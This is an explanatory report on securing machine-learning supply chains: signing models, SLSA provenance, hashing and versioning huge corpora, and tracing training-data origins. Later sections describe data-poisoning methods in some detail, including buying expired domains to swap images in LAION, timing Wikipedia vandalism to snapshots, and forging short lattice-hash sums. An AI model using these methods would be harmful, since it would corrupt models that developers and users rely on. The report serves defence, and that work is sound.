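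A larger organisation can run its own certificate authority to issue certificates to its release teams. Customers need to trust only the organisation's root certificate, which is used to verify all the others, so the organisation can replace an employee's key without contacting every customer. A company that already signs its software this way has little new to set up, but outsiders can't monitor what it signs unless it also publishes a log. An organisation can also run a private copy of Sigstore, which provides short-lived certificates and a log.

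### Signing a model with many files

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) presents a standard that applies these pieces to models. An OMS signature is a separate file, in Sigstore's bundle format, that lists every file in the model with its digest. One signature covers the whole list. OMS works with any model format and every kind of key described above.

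A released model often consists of dozens of files, including weights split into pieces, a configuration and a tokenizer. Signing each file separately would let an attacker combine genuine files that don't belong together, such as this year's weights with last year's tokenizer. Every signature would still be valid, but the model would process its input incorrectly. A single signature over the list of all the files prevents this.

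Giving each file its own digest also saves work. Software can hash several files at once, and can hash portions of a very large file separately. CoSAI points out that when a hub offers the same model in several formats, a user can check only the files they need. With a single signature over everything, the checker would have to read every byte to verify even one small file. Red Hat says the checker would also have to load the whole model into memory, but that seems overstated, because a hash function can read a file piece by piece.

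Users should check what they exclude, because an attacker could alter files at any path the tool is told to ignore and verification would not detect the change. IBM's command skips two items that belong to the version-control system, which is harmless.

OMS covers datasets only in a limited sense. In April, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) named dataset signatures as a next step. In July, *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) proposed recording models, datasets and associated files in a single manifest, and the OMS announcement lists datasets among the files one signature can cover. The university group could probably sign its three files with the tool today, since hashing works the same way for any file. The signature would show that the files had not changed since signing, but not where the questions came from.

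The same limit applies to models. CoSAI distinguishes claims about integrity (this model has this digest), provenance (somebody made it by this process from these inputs) and other properties, such as a test score. Version 1.1.1 of the OMS software, released in October 2025 and still listed as the latest in May 2026, produces only integrity claims. Its statement has room for further claims, which Sigstore intends to use for model-card information. Signed provenance is also planned but not yet supported. A separate experimental tool from the same project generates provenance for models built on GitHub or Google Cloud, but it isn't part of the signing package.

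### SLSA's levels and the provenance record

SLSA provides the missing format for provenance, along with rules about who may write it. Version 1.2 divides its requirements into tracks, each with its own levels. The build track concerns the process that turns inputs into a finished file:

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the producer built the file, which may be incomplete and unsigned | Honest mistakes |
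| L2 | A hosted build platform that writes and signs the record itself | Changes after the build |
| L3 | A hardened platform that keeps builds from affecting one another and keeps the signing key away from the producer's build steps | Changes during the build |

At L1, anyone can forge the record easily. At L2, forging it takes a deliberate attack, though perhaps an easy one. At L3, a forger has to exploit a vulnerability, which SLSA considers beyond the ability of most attackers. The main difference between L2 and L3 is that L3 keeps the signing key away from the producer's own build script. If the script could read the key, anyone who altered the script could sign a false record.

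The source track, new in version 1.2, covers how people change source code. Level 2 focuses on keeping the history of each change, and level 3 on continuously enforcing the repository owner's rules. In an example from SLSA (2025), a program checks one version of the code and issues a verification summary, an attestation that the version passed and reached source level 3. Others can rely on the summary instead of repeating the check.

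For a model, the source track could cover training scripts, configurations and filtering code, because SLSA defines a source as something that people directly wrote or reviewed. A web crawl doesn't fit this definition because nobody has reviewed its billions of pages. It would instead count as a dependency, an input that comes from outside.

A provenance record is an in-toto statement with a particular predicate. The SLSA schema divides the predicate into a build definition, which describes the inputs, and run details, which describe one execution. A laboratory that wanted to describe a training run like Olmo 3's could fill in the record as follows:

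| Field | Content for a training run | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Digests of the final weights | Few; one digest of the manifest can stand for many files |
| Build type | An identifier for this kind of training job | Recipients must know how to interpret it |
| External parameters | Settings the team chose, such as the data mix and learning rate | The team may change them during the run |
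| Internal parameters | Settings the platform chose, such as the machines | They may change after a crash |
| Resolved dependencies | Digests of the token files, training code, container and starting checkpoint | SLSA does not guarantee a complete list |
| Builder | The cluster that ran the job | It may belong to the laboratory itself |

### Where training differs from a software build

The most serious problem is that the list of inputs can be incomplete. Under SLSA, dependencies are listed only on a best-effort basis, even at L3, and a build can fetch more inputs after it starts. A training job could therefore stream documents from a server missing from the record and still meet L3. An early draft of SLSA had a fourth level that required a complete list and ruled out undeclared inputs, but in version 1.2 this is only a possible future addition. Outsiders can't check the list by repeating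 the training, as they sometimes can by rebuilding ordinary software, and a few unlisted documents might be the ones that planted a backdoor.

Even a complete list of inputs would not show their quality. A SLSA level applies only to one build, not to the inputs it used. A model could therefore reach L3 even if it was trained on a dataset at L0, and a recipient would discover this only by looking for the dataset's own records.

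SLSA also describes a build as one job that starts with fixed parameters, runs and produces an output. The Olmo 3 run does not fit this description because it crashed and restarted over a period of weeks. A laboratory could treat each stretch between restarts as a separate build and declare the previous checkpoint as an input, which would produce a chain of records linked by the checkpoints' digests. L3 requires that builds not influence one another. A checkpoint that the platform hashes and records would arguably be acceptable as an ordinary input, but a shared disk where one job leaves unrecorded files for the next would not be.

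Engineers may also intervene during a long run by lowering the learning rate, skipping a batch of data that destabilises training, or going back to an earlier checkpoint. If they stop the job and restart it with a new configuration, the new record can show the change. If they log in to the machines and edit a setting while the job is running, the platform may still report the original parameters. The laboratory would have to block such access, or have the platform log every intervention and include the log in the record.

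The record is only as trustworthy as the builder named in it. The documentation for *package v1*, a code library for provenance records, states that the builder's identity implies that the build definition is accurate and complete. The builder could be a cloud company, but many large laboratories train on clusters they control and so act as their own builder. Such a laboratory can still use SLSA to protect itself against a rogue employee, which SLSA counts as a legitimate use, but an outside buyer has to trust the laboratory as a whole.

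SLSA can describe any kind of file, including a model, but version 1.2 has no track for models or data. Its listed future directions are a stricter build level and a track for the operation of build platforms, and neither is specific to AI.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) goes much further, proposing a chain of signed records that runs from the training corpus through the weights and any quantized copy to each answer a deployed model gives. Each record would include the hash of the one before, which would make it hard to alter a record unnoticed. A developer could still easily write a false record. In Sharif's sample record for a corpus, the developer only declares that all the data is licensed. Sharif submitted the proposal as a draft to the IETF, a body that sets internet standards, but anyone may do so and the draft has no official standing. It was due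 to expire on 2 October 2026.

### Deciding what to accept

The software can check signatures and digests by itself, but the recipient has to write the rules for what counts as acceptable. The recipient needs to do this before downloading anything, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever has arrived.

An organisation needs a rule about whose signatures to accept, because an impostor can also produce a valid one. CoSAI recommends checking the signer's identity against the organisation's policy before checking the integrity of the files. SLSA suggests examining a few build platforms carefully and then accepting their signatures automatically, because no organisation can investigate the maker of every file it uses.

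The rules should also limit what each signer can vouch for. A hospital might accept the university group's signature on medical datasets but not on model weights. It might trust an outside evaluator only on test scores, and a hub only on who uploaded a file and when. Without such limits, an attacker who stole the evaluator's login could sign a set of weights, and the hospital's software would accept them because the evaluator was on its list.

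The recipient then has to decide what the claims must contain. A policy could require release 2 or later, a particular training pipeline, or datasets from an approved list. CoSAI notes that a policy can also include conditions unrelated to the signature, such as a ban on pickle files, which can run code when opened.

Missing records cause the most trouble. CoSAI expects that organisations will sometimes receive models from partners who provide only basic signatures, or models built on components without detailed attestations. It recommends fallback arrangements that preserve whatever checking is still possible, but doesn't specify them, and a careless fallback can defeat the whole system. OMS signatures are separate files, so an attacker who has altered a model can delete its signature. The attack succeeds if the recipient's software assumes that an unsigned model predates signing and accepts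 it.

A safer policy would depend on whether the producer signs its releases. If the university group signs every release, the hospital should reject an unsigned copy. If a producer has never signed anything, the hospital could allow the model for limited uses, record its digest on arrival and reject later copies that differ. This would reveal any later substitution, but it would not show that the first copy was genuine. The hospital could also have its own security team examine the model and sign it, provided the attestation covered only what the team had checked.

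An insider could replace a model's weights between the end of training and publication, so CoSAI advises developers to sign a file as soon as it exists and again when they publish it. Recipients should check the signature after downloading and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory, since someone could alter the files on disk in between. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a tool that builds this check into Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines.

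If a signer turns out to have made a false claim, the recipient can remove that signer from its list of trusted signers, but this only affects future decisions. To find the models it has already accepted because of that signer's attestations, the recipient needs to have kept the attestations and a record of which rule it used to accept each model.

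## How can a very large corpus be hashed and kept under version control?

A laptop can hash the university group's three files in an instant, but a training corpus can take hours just to read from storage. Developers also keep adding crawls, adjusting filters and removing pages. The hashing method determines how much work they must repeat after each change and what they can later prove about a single document.

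A corpus of 15 trillion tokens, stored at four bytes per token, would fill 60 terabytes (TB). If the average document has 1,000 tokens, the corpus contains 15 billion documents averaging 4,000 bytes. I chose these numbers to keep the arithmetic easy, but the scale is realistic. Olmo 3's mix of about 6 trillion tokens would fill about 24 TB in the same format.

### One long stream or many files

SHA-256 reads its input in small blocks, in order. It combines each block with the result from the block before, and the last result is the digest. A second processor can't start in the middle, because it would need a result that the first has not yet computed. If we also assume that one stream runs at 1 gigabyte (GB) per second, hashing the corpus takes 60,000 seconds, or about 17 hours. If someone then corrects a typo in the first document, the software has to hash the whole corpus again.

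The simplest way to speed up hashing is to split the corpus into files and hash many of them at once, but storage bandwidth limits the gain. With 64 ideal streams, the job takes about 16 minutes if storage can deliver 64 GB per second. At 10 GB per second, it takes 100 minutes, however many processors are available. A laboratory can avoid a separate reading pass by hashing each file as the pipeline writes it.

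If each file holds 1 GB, the manifest has 60,000 entries and less than 2 megabytes (MB) of digests. The laboratory can hash the manifest and sign the result in the usual way. When one file changes, the software rehashes only that file and the manifest. Many laboratories probably need nothing more elaborate. But to prove that one document belongs to the corpus, the laboratory would have to hand over the whole 1 GB file that contains it, which holds about 250,000 documents.

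### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes that proof much smaller. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define one for public logs of website certificates and note that the mechanism could log any kind of data. For four documents, the calculation is:

```
leaf 1 = H(0, document 1)       leaf 2 = H(0, document 2)
leaf 3 = H(0, document 3)       leaf 4 = H(0, document 4)

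left   = H(1, leaf 1, leaf 2)   right  = H(1, leaf 3, leaf 4)

root   = H(1, left, right)
```

H is an ordinary hash function such as SHA-256, and the root serves as the digest of the whole list. The 0 and 1 at the front distinguish documents from pairs of digests. Without them, an attacker could present two joined leaf digests as a document, and the root would still match.

To prove that document 3 is in the corpus, the laboratory supplies the document, leaf 4 and the left-hand digest. The recipient hashes the document to get leaf 3, combines it with leaf 4, and combines that result with the left-hand digest. The recipient then compares the final digest with the signed root, without needing to see any other document. Each doubling of the corpus adds one digest to the proof, so a proof for a corpus of 15 billion documents has about 34 digests, or roughly 1,100 bytes.

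Processors can hash the leaves in parallel. The leaf digests take up 480 GB at 32 bytes each, and the whole tree takes about twice that. A laboratory could save space by discarding the lower levels and recomputing them when it needs a proof.

When a document changes, the software recomputes only the digests on the path from that document to the root. Removing a document takes more work, because every later document moves up one place and many of the pairs change. Leaving an empty marker in the removed document's place avoids this.

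The tree can also show that documents have only been added to a corpus, never changed or removed. Suppose a publisher adds a new crawl every month and signs each new root. Laurie and colleagues describe a consistency proof, a short list of digests showing that the earlier documents are still there, unchanged and in the same order. For 15 billion documents, the proof needs at most 35 digests. The publisher could still show different roots to different people, so recipients need a way to compare the roots they receive.

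### Adding the hashes together

In the third method, the software hashes every document separately and adds up the results. Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes a version called LtHash, which the company uses to distribute configuration data to many servers. Each server has to check its copy after every update. With a Merkle tree, the check is fast only for servers that keep the entire tree in memory. LtHash avoids this with a sum:

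```
LtHash(D) = h(1, d1) + h(2, d2) + … + h(n, dn)     mod 65,536
```

Here d1 to dn are the documents, and h turns each one, together with its number, into a list of 1,024 values between 0 and 65,535. The software adds up all the first values, then all the second values, and so on. "Mod 65,536" means that each total starts again from zero when it reaches 65,536. The result is 2,048 bytes long, however many documents there are.

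A toy version with three values per document shows how removal works. Suppose three documents hash to (3, 7, 2), (9, 1, 4) and (5, 5, 8). Adding these position by position and keeping only the last digit of each total gives (7, 3, 4). To remove the second document, the software subtracts its hash in the same way and gets (8, 2, 0). This is the sum of the other two hashes, and the software gets it without rereading those documents.

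Cryptographers call this lattice hashing, after the mathematical problem its security depends on. Many machines can each add up part of a corpus and then combine their totals, and the order of the additions doesn't matter. That suits training, because the software usually shuffles the documents first.

The main drawback of lattice hashing is that nobody can prove from the sum that it includes a particular document. Prumo, Cesena and colleagues (2024), in *Homomorphic Hashing of Account State*, accepted this when they chose the method for Solana, a blockchain they wanted to scale to billions of accounts. They judged that Merkle trees would not scale, because the software would have to sort the accounts and maintain a lot of intermediate data. They also shortened the 2,048-byte sum by hashing it to an ordinary 32-byte value. A laboratory could sign that value and publish the full sum beside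 it.

Hashing each document to 2,048 bytes takes extra computation, since the output is about half the size of the average 4,000-byte document. For the assumed corpus, the software has to generate about 31 TB of hash output, although it can discard each hash after adding it to the running total.

| | One sequential hash | Merkle tree | Lattice hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can processors share the work? | No | Yes | Yes |
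| Size of the corpus digest | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 2,048 bytes |
| Proof that one document belongs | The whole corpus | About 34 digests | None |
| Work after removing a document | Rehash everything from that point on | About 34 digests, if a marker fills the gap | Hash the document and subtract |
| Check in shuffled order | No | Yes, with a proof or a stored position for each document | Yes |
| Does the digest fix the order? | Yes | Yes | Only if each document's number gives its place |

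Order matters in training. Ai2, for example, saved selected mathematics, code and question-answering text for late in the Olmo 3 run. The lattice digest records the planned order only if each document's number gives its place in the sequence. The software can still add the hashes in any order without changing the digest. The digest would not show whether the training software followed the plan.

Leaving out the numbers also hides some repetitions. RunTime Machines' *lthash-rs* (2023), an implementation of LtHash, warns that adding the same input 65,536 times produces a collision, meaning that two different collections have the same digest. This happens because every total wraps around to its starting value. An attacker could therefore add 65,536 copies of a planted document without changing the digest. Giving each copy its own number prevents this.

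### Why the sum has to be long

A 32-byte digest is long enough for SHA-256 or a Merkle tree, but not for a sum of document hashes. To replace a file without changing its SHA-256 digest, an attacker has to find a second file with exactly the same digest. With a sum, the attacker can prepare slightly different versions of many documents and look for a combination in which the changes to the sum cancel out.

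Wagner's *A Generalized Birthday Problem* showed how to search for such combinations efficiently. The method sorts candidates into lists and keeps the pairs that agree in some of their digits. It then pairs the results to agree in more digits, and repeats this until the whole sum is right. Having more documents to vary allows more lists, so the search takes fewer steps. One design for network disks used a 256-bit sum. Wagner found that an attacker could construct a 128-block message with any chosen digest in about 2<sup>40</sup> steps, or about 2<sup>28</sup> (some 270 million) by exploiting a further weakness. He concluded that sums of this kind need well over 1,600 bits to resist an attacker who can perform 2<sup>80</sup> steps.

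An LtHash hash is 2,048 bytes (16,384 bits) long. Prumo and colleagues rely on that length for security against attacks of 2<sup>128</sup> steps, citing the analysis that Lewi, Kim, Maykov and Weis published in 2019 alongside Facebook's implementation.

### Sentry

*Sentry*, by Andrew Gan and Zahra Ghodsi of Purdue University, is the main attempt so far to build these methods into machine-learning software. Gan and Ghodsi want developers to check datasets and models every time they load them, because an insider could alter the stored files after the first check. They cite an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance. Ordinary signing tools hash data on the central processor (CPU), but fast training systems may send data straight from storage to the graphics processor (GPU), so Sentry hashes it there.

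For a model, Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks in parallel and combines the results in a Merkle tree or a lattice sum. It can also produce a digest for each layer, which would show which layers fine-tuning changed. For a dataset, it hashes each sample as a batch arrives and keeps a separate lattice sum for each source. Samples from several suppliers can arrive in any order. At the end, Sentry compares each sum with the digest the supplier signed.

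Gan and Ghodsi ran their main tests on one NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory, and compared it with a 64-core AMD processor. The models ranged from ResNet152, an image classifier with 60 million weights, to GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion. The datasets were CIFAR10, with 50,000 small training images, and HellaSwag, with about 40,000 short texts.

With Merkle trees, Sentry's largest speed-up over the CPU for models was 269 times, for GPT2-XL with the SHA-3 hash function. With SHA-256, which most signing tools use, the speed-up was only 1.1 to 30 times, because modern CPUs have built-in instructions for it. The comparison also favors the GPU, since the CPU baseline hashes the whole model in sequence. Splitting the model into files and using more of the 64 cores would narrow the gap. With lattice hashing, Sentry hashed GPT2-XL up to 500 times faster than a CPU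 version that Gan and Ghodsi wrote for the comparison.

For datasets, Gan and Ghodsi report a speed-up of up to 180 times, but only for what they call the time-critical phases of authentication. The whole data pipeline ran up to 27 times faster for the images and 10 times faster for the texts, and some of that gain probably came from also moving image processing to the GPU. A more useful result is that, with small batches, authentication's share of pipeline time fell from 41% to 13% for the images and from 76% to 5% for the texts. Going from one source to 128 made authentication only 15% slower.

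These results provide little evidence about training at the largest scale. The CIFAR10 training images contain about 150 MB of raw data, and the assumed corpus is 390,000 times larger. GPT2-XL has a twentieth as many weights as the larger Olmo 3 model, which Ai2 trained on as many as 1,024 processors. Lattice sums from that many processors would be easy to combine, but Gan and Ghodsi did not test this. Loading the data took up to 84% of the pipeline's time in their tests, and faster hashing does not speed up a slow storage system.

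The dataset digest also seems too short. Sentry follows Facebook's implementation but uses 64 bytes, one thirty-second of Facebook's length. For 512 bits, Wagner's formula gives roughly 2<sup>45</sup> steps, or some 40 trillion, which a well-equipped attacker could manage. The attacker would have to vary about three million documents, a tiny share of 15 billion. This estimate is extrapolated from Wagner's result, and nobody has demonstrated the attack on Sentry. A longer sum would fix the problem, which the Merkle option for models doesn't have.

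Even with a longer sum, software checking shuffled data can compare the total only after it has read every sample, by which time the model has trained on any that somebody altered. If the run stops before reading its full mix, as the first phase of the larger Olmo 3 run apparently did, the total never matches. A Merkle proof attached to each document would let the software reject an altered document before training on it, but the proofs for the assumed corpus would add about 16 TB. A compromise that needs less storage is to sign a separate digest for each file and check the file as it loads.

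### What to hash: pages, text or tokens

A document has a different digest at each stage of processing, and each digest is useful for a different purpose. Hashing the raw page is best for checking a crawl against what its publisher released, or for repeating the text extraction with better software. It is poor for recognising the same article twice, because a new advertisement or date on the page changes the digest.

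A person checking whether an article was in the corpus would search for the cleaned text. Deduplication software often hashes this text anyway, as Ai2's did. But the digest depends on small details of the cleaning. If a new version of the extraction tool leaves one extra space between paragraphs, every affected document gets a new digest, even though it reads the same.

A developer who wants to link a dataset to a training run should hash the token files, because tokens are closest to what the model reads. The digests depend on the tokenizer and the storage format, since the same tokens give a different digest when stored at four bytes each than at eight. A person can't read the files without the tokenizer, so the record should also include the tokenizer's digest.

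Gan and Ghodsi hash each sample before it is encoded for storage. For an image, they hash the pixel values rather than the compressed file, so repacking the dataset does not invalidate its signature. This works only if every decoder produces exactly the same pixels, which lossy image formats do not guarantee. As they describe it, the hash also leaves out the image's label. If so, an attacker could relabel stop signs as speed limits and the digest would still match. A digest for training data should cover everything the training software uses, including labels.

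None of the three digests can replace the others, so a careful laboratory would keep all three, at least for whole files. Keeping two 32-byte digests for each document, one of the raw page and one of the cleaned text, would take 960 GB for the assumed corpus, less than 2% of the size of the token files.

### Keeping the link through each change

The digest of the cleaned text has no recognizable relation to the digest of the raw page. Without an attestation for each step in between, the laboratory has no evidence that the two are related, even if both digests are correct.

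Deduplication makes this harder because what happens to one document depends on the others. Suppose a news agency's article appeared on 40 websites and the software kept one copy. If the record gives only the address of that copy, the owners of the other 39 sites would not find their addresses in it. The laboratory would need to record the discarded addresses as well. Some pipelines, including Ai2's, also cut passages that recur across documents, so an outsider would need the rest of the corpus to repeat the cleaning of a single page.

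During training, the software may draw documents from several sources in set proportions or skip some of them. The corpus digest therefore identifies the data available to the model, which may be more than it read. If the choice of documents depends only on the proportions, the software version and the random seed, the laboratory can record those and reconstruct the sequence later. If engineers skip a batch or a filter rejects documents as they load, the laboratory needs a log of what the software actually used. Recording an eight-byte number for each document would take only 120 GB. When the team changes the mix partway through a run, the log should give the new version's digest and the training step at which it took effect.

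### Storing many versions

Storing a complete copy of a 60 TB corpus after every change would soon become expensive, so Hugging Face splits files into chunks and stores identical chunks only once. Its *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification* describes how the software cuts each file into chunks of about 64 kilobytes (KB) and identifies each chunk by its hash. A new version of a file is then a new list of chunks, most of which Hugging Face already has.

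The software calculates a simple hash over a small window of bytes as it moves through the file, and cuts the file wherever the result matches a certain pattern. The boundaries therefore move with the content, and an insertion changes only the chunks around it. If the software cut the file every 64 KB instead, a sentence inserted near the beginning would shift the text in every later chunk and change all of their hashes.

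Some data loaders, including OLMo-core's simplest one, join documents together and cut the result into training examples of equal length. Removing one document then changes every example after it. If a laboratory had hashed the examples, one early deletion would make almost all its digests invalid. Hashing the documents before joining them avoids this.

Hugging Face groups the chunks into containers of up to 64 MB. IETF's *XET* (2025), a draft specification for the same kind of storage, uses a Merkle tree to compute each container's hash from the chunk hashes. The assumed corpus would have around 900 million chunks and about 30 GB of digests, compared with 480 GB if each document were hashed separately.

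How much space this saves depends on where the changes fall. A 64 KB chunk holds about 16 documents of average length. If a laboratory removed 1% of the documents at random, about 15% of the chunks would change and it would upload about 9 TB. It would upload far less if the removed documents all came from a few websites and the files were sorted by website. Smaller chunks would also reduce the upload, but Hugging Face's *From Chunks to Blocks* (2025) warns that the smallest possible chunks create significant overheads.

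Once the hub has stored a file's content, nobody can modify it there, so an old version stays unchanged for as long as the hub keeps it. A version name such as "latest" can later point to different files, so a training record should give the digest of the version it used.

### Deleting a document from a permanent record

A laboratory may have to delete documents because of a privacy request, a copyright dispute or the discovery of illegal images. It also needs a permanent record of what each model trained on. If the corpus has a single sequential hash, any deletion makes the old record impossible to verify, because nobody can recompute the digest without the deleted data.

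A laboratory that hashes its corpus with a Merkle tree can delete a document and keep its 32-byte leaf digest. An auditor can still recompute the old root and see that exactly one document is missing and what position it held, but not what it said. A laboratory could use the same procedure to delete a planted document that embarrassed it, so it should record each deletion in a signed note with the date and the reason. In serious cases, an outsider could examine the document before the laboratory deletes it.

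With lattice hashing, the laboratory removes a document by subtracting its hash from the corpus's sum, and keeps the hash so that the new sum can be checked against the old one. The subtraction is easy to check, but anyone can subtract any value from a sum, and without the document nobody can show that the value came from a document in the corpus.

A digest can reveal a deleted document if its contents are easy to guess. If the document was a name and a telephone number, someone could hash every likely combination and see which one matches. To limit this risk, Hugging Face's servers never send out raw chunk hashes, and users can find matches only for data they already have. A laboratory can protect its leaf digests by adding a secret random number to each document before hashing it. If it destroys the number along with the document, guessing no longer works. At sixteen bytes per document,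 the numbers would take up 240 GB. Outsiders would then need the laboratory's help to search the list for their own work. Regulators may still question whether keeping even this digest is acceptable.

The laboratory should publish only the root in a public transparency log, because entries there are permanent. The root of a tree with 15 billion documents reveals practically nothing about any one of them.

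Deleting text from storage can take longer than removing it from the latest version of the corpus. Older versions still refer to the same chunks, and other people's repositories may too, because the hub shares identical chunks between repositories. The host has to deal with every version that contains the text.

Deleting a document from the corpus does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. The model's attestation should therefore keep the digest of the corpus version used in training. Replacing it with the digest of the cleaned corpus would make the record false.

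## How is the origin of training data established, and why is the record often missing or wrong?

Developers use records such as a web address, a licence label on a hub, a sentence in a paper or a supplier's contract to establish who wrote a document, how it reached the laboratory and on what terms. A digest doesn't show any of this. Different people write the records at different times, and some of the information is usually lost when a dataset changes hands.

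### One page's route into a model

Suppose a retired vet runs a website about goats. One page gives doses for a deworming drug, and a line at the bottom allows non-commercial copying with credit to her.

Common Crawl copies the page into a WARC file, which keeps the address, the time and the server's full response, including the footer. This is the best record of its origin that the page will ever have. The file shows what a server at that address sent to the crawler at that time, but it doesn't show that the vet wrote the text. She may have copied the text from the drug's leaflet, or an intruder may have changed the dose the night before the crawl.

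A laboratory then extracts the text with software that drops menus, advertisements and footers. This removes the vet's conditions, though the address normally survives in a field beside the text. Next, the laboratory removes duplicates. A farm-supplies shop has copied the page word for word, and the software happens to keep the shop's copy, so the record now gives the address of somebody who didn't write the page.

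The laboratory publishes its corpus, and a university group picks out the pages on animal care. The group uses a language model to turn each page into a question and an answer, then uploads the result to a hub. The file has columns for the questions and answers but not for the web addresses of the pages. The group released its code under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and whoever fills in the hub's form enters "MIT" for the data as well.

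Finally, a company combines this dataset with 300 others to fine-tune an assistant for farmers, and records the dataset's name, digest and licence label. If the assistant later recommends ten times the safe dose, the company can trace the answer to the university group's dataset but no further. To find the original page, it would have to search a web crawl for text that a model has since reworded.

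Nobody in this story lied, and each party could have signed a truthful attestation of which file it received and passed on. Those attestations would have led back to the vet's page only if each party had also passed on the earlier information.

Source addresses take up too little storage to explain why records are missing. If an address averages 80 bytes, keeping one for each document in the 15-billion-document corpus assumed earlier would take 1.2 TB, or 2% of the corpus. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, say records are missing because of the effort of attributing data on this scale and because growing copyright scrutiny gives developers a reason not to name their sources. They also observe that developers treat popular collections as single objects, although each is a chain of sources that successive people have repackaged and sometimes relicensed.

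### Datasets that list addresses

Many image datasets list the web addresses of images without including the images themselves, whereas text corpora often keep the text but lose its address. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion web addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and publishing copies of them could raise privacy and copyright problems. Anyone training on the dataset downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years after the dataset's publisher looked at them.

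*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit the delay between a dataset's publication and its download. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy them. A buyer who sets up a server at the old address can send any image to people who download the dataset, while the caption and address in the list stay the same. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later user see different content.

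"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" (Carlini et al., 2023) examined every domain in ten datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. An attacker who spent $60 a year on these domains could control at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired. But even COYO-700M had 0.1% of its images on expired domains when it was released in August 2022, and those domains cost less than $1,000 in total. Collecting the image addresses had taken nearly a year, and some of the domains collected early had expired by the time of release.

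To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each, logged the requests, and answered them all with a "not found" error. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

To test the effect, Carlini and colleagues swapped images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match images with text. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. In a second test, replacing the same number made a safety filter flag a chosen harmless picture as indecent more than 90% of the time. The researchers assumed the attacker had $1,000 to spend in these tests rather than $60, because the attacker couldn't change the captions and had to find domains with suitable ones.

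The researchers found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack. They had the original images for the Conceptual Captions 3M dataset, and only one domain in it looked suspicious. A speculator had bought that domain and was returning an advertisement for every image request.

### The digest check and the images it rejects

As a remedy, they proposed that the publisher add the SHA-256 digest of each image to the list and that the download software discard any image whose digest doesn't match. An attacker who buys a domain could then remove images from the dataset but couldn't replace them.

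However, websites constantly recompress images, crop them, or replace them with sharper versions. These changes are harmless, but each one produces a new digest. Carlini and colleagues compared the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, downloaded in 2018, with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had their original digests. A digest check would therefore discard 1.8 million images, nearly all of them probably harmless, and leave a third of the dataset.

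A perceptual hash, which gives similar values for pictures that look alike, would keep most of them. COYO-700M includes such hashes, which are useful for spotting ordinary changes. But they give little protection against deliberate substitution, because an attacker can design a poisoned image to have nearly the same perceptual hash as the original.

After hearing from Carlini and colleagues, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, published SHA-256 digests. The researchers also added an option to check digests to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they logged. Adoption elsewhere was poor. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no digests. Two older collections of celebrity faces had digests, but of the six most popular download scripts for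 each, only one checked files against them.

Carlini and colleagues also report that the original image files of LAION-400M no longer existed. Its digests were therefore presumably computed from a later download, so any image that somebody had replaced before then would match its digest and pass as genuine.

### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia, by contrast, publishes complete copies of its text, so everyone who downloads a given copy gets the same content. Carlini and colleagues found a weakness in how Wikipedia made the copies.

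In 2022, English Wikipedia made a copy of its articles on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs copied the articles in numerical order over most of a day. Their pace hardly varied, so Carlini and colleagues could use the previous copy to predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could insert false text shortly before that time. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but false text copied before they removed it would stay in that copy permanently.

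They combined the prediction errors with 18 months of data on how quickly editors undo changes, and estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. For 35 other languages in a popular dataset, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%. They made no edits, and they concede that Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing and bans on abusive accounts would keep a real attacker well below these levels. But an attacker interested in a single subject would need only a few articles.

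A digest can't prevent this attack, because the false text is already in the file. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy for a day so that trusted editors' corrections could be included before release. In their data, editors had undone about 50% of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day.

Better origin records would also help laboratories check their data after training. For example, Wikipedia gives every version of an article its own revision number. A laboratory that keeps this number with the text can look up whether editors rejected that version.

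### Licences that are missing or wrong

For a dataset that has passed through several hands, the licence label is often the only statement about origin that a user sees. Mahari and colleagues checked how reliable these labels were in 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 datasets. They gathered what GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code reported about each dataset. Annotators then looked for a licence that the dataset's creators had given to the data, rather than to the code released with it. Legal experts helped sort the licences by permitted use into commercial, non-commercial, academic only or unspecified.

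Between 69% and 72% of the datasets, depending on the site, had no licence listed. The annotators reduced the share without a known licence to about 30% by reading papers and repositories, so for many datasets the information existed but was missing from the sites where users look.

Existing labels were often wrong. Hugging Face showed a licence for 569 of the datasets, but the annotators agreed with the licence category for only 260. For another 175, they could find no licence for the data. A further 122 were labelled as allowing commercial use, although their creators had restricted them to non-commercial or academic use. Mahari and colleagues attribute the overly permissive labels to contributors who mistake the licence on a repository's code for a licence on its data, as in the goat example.

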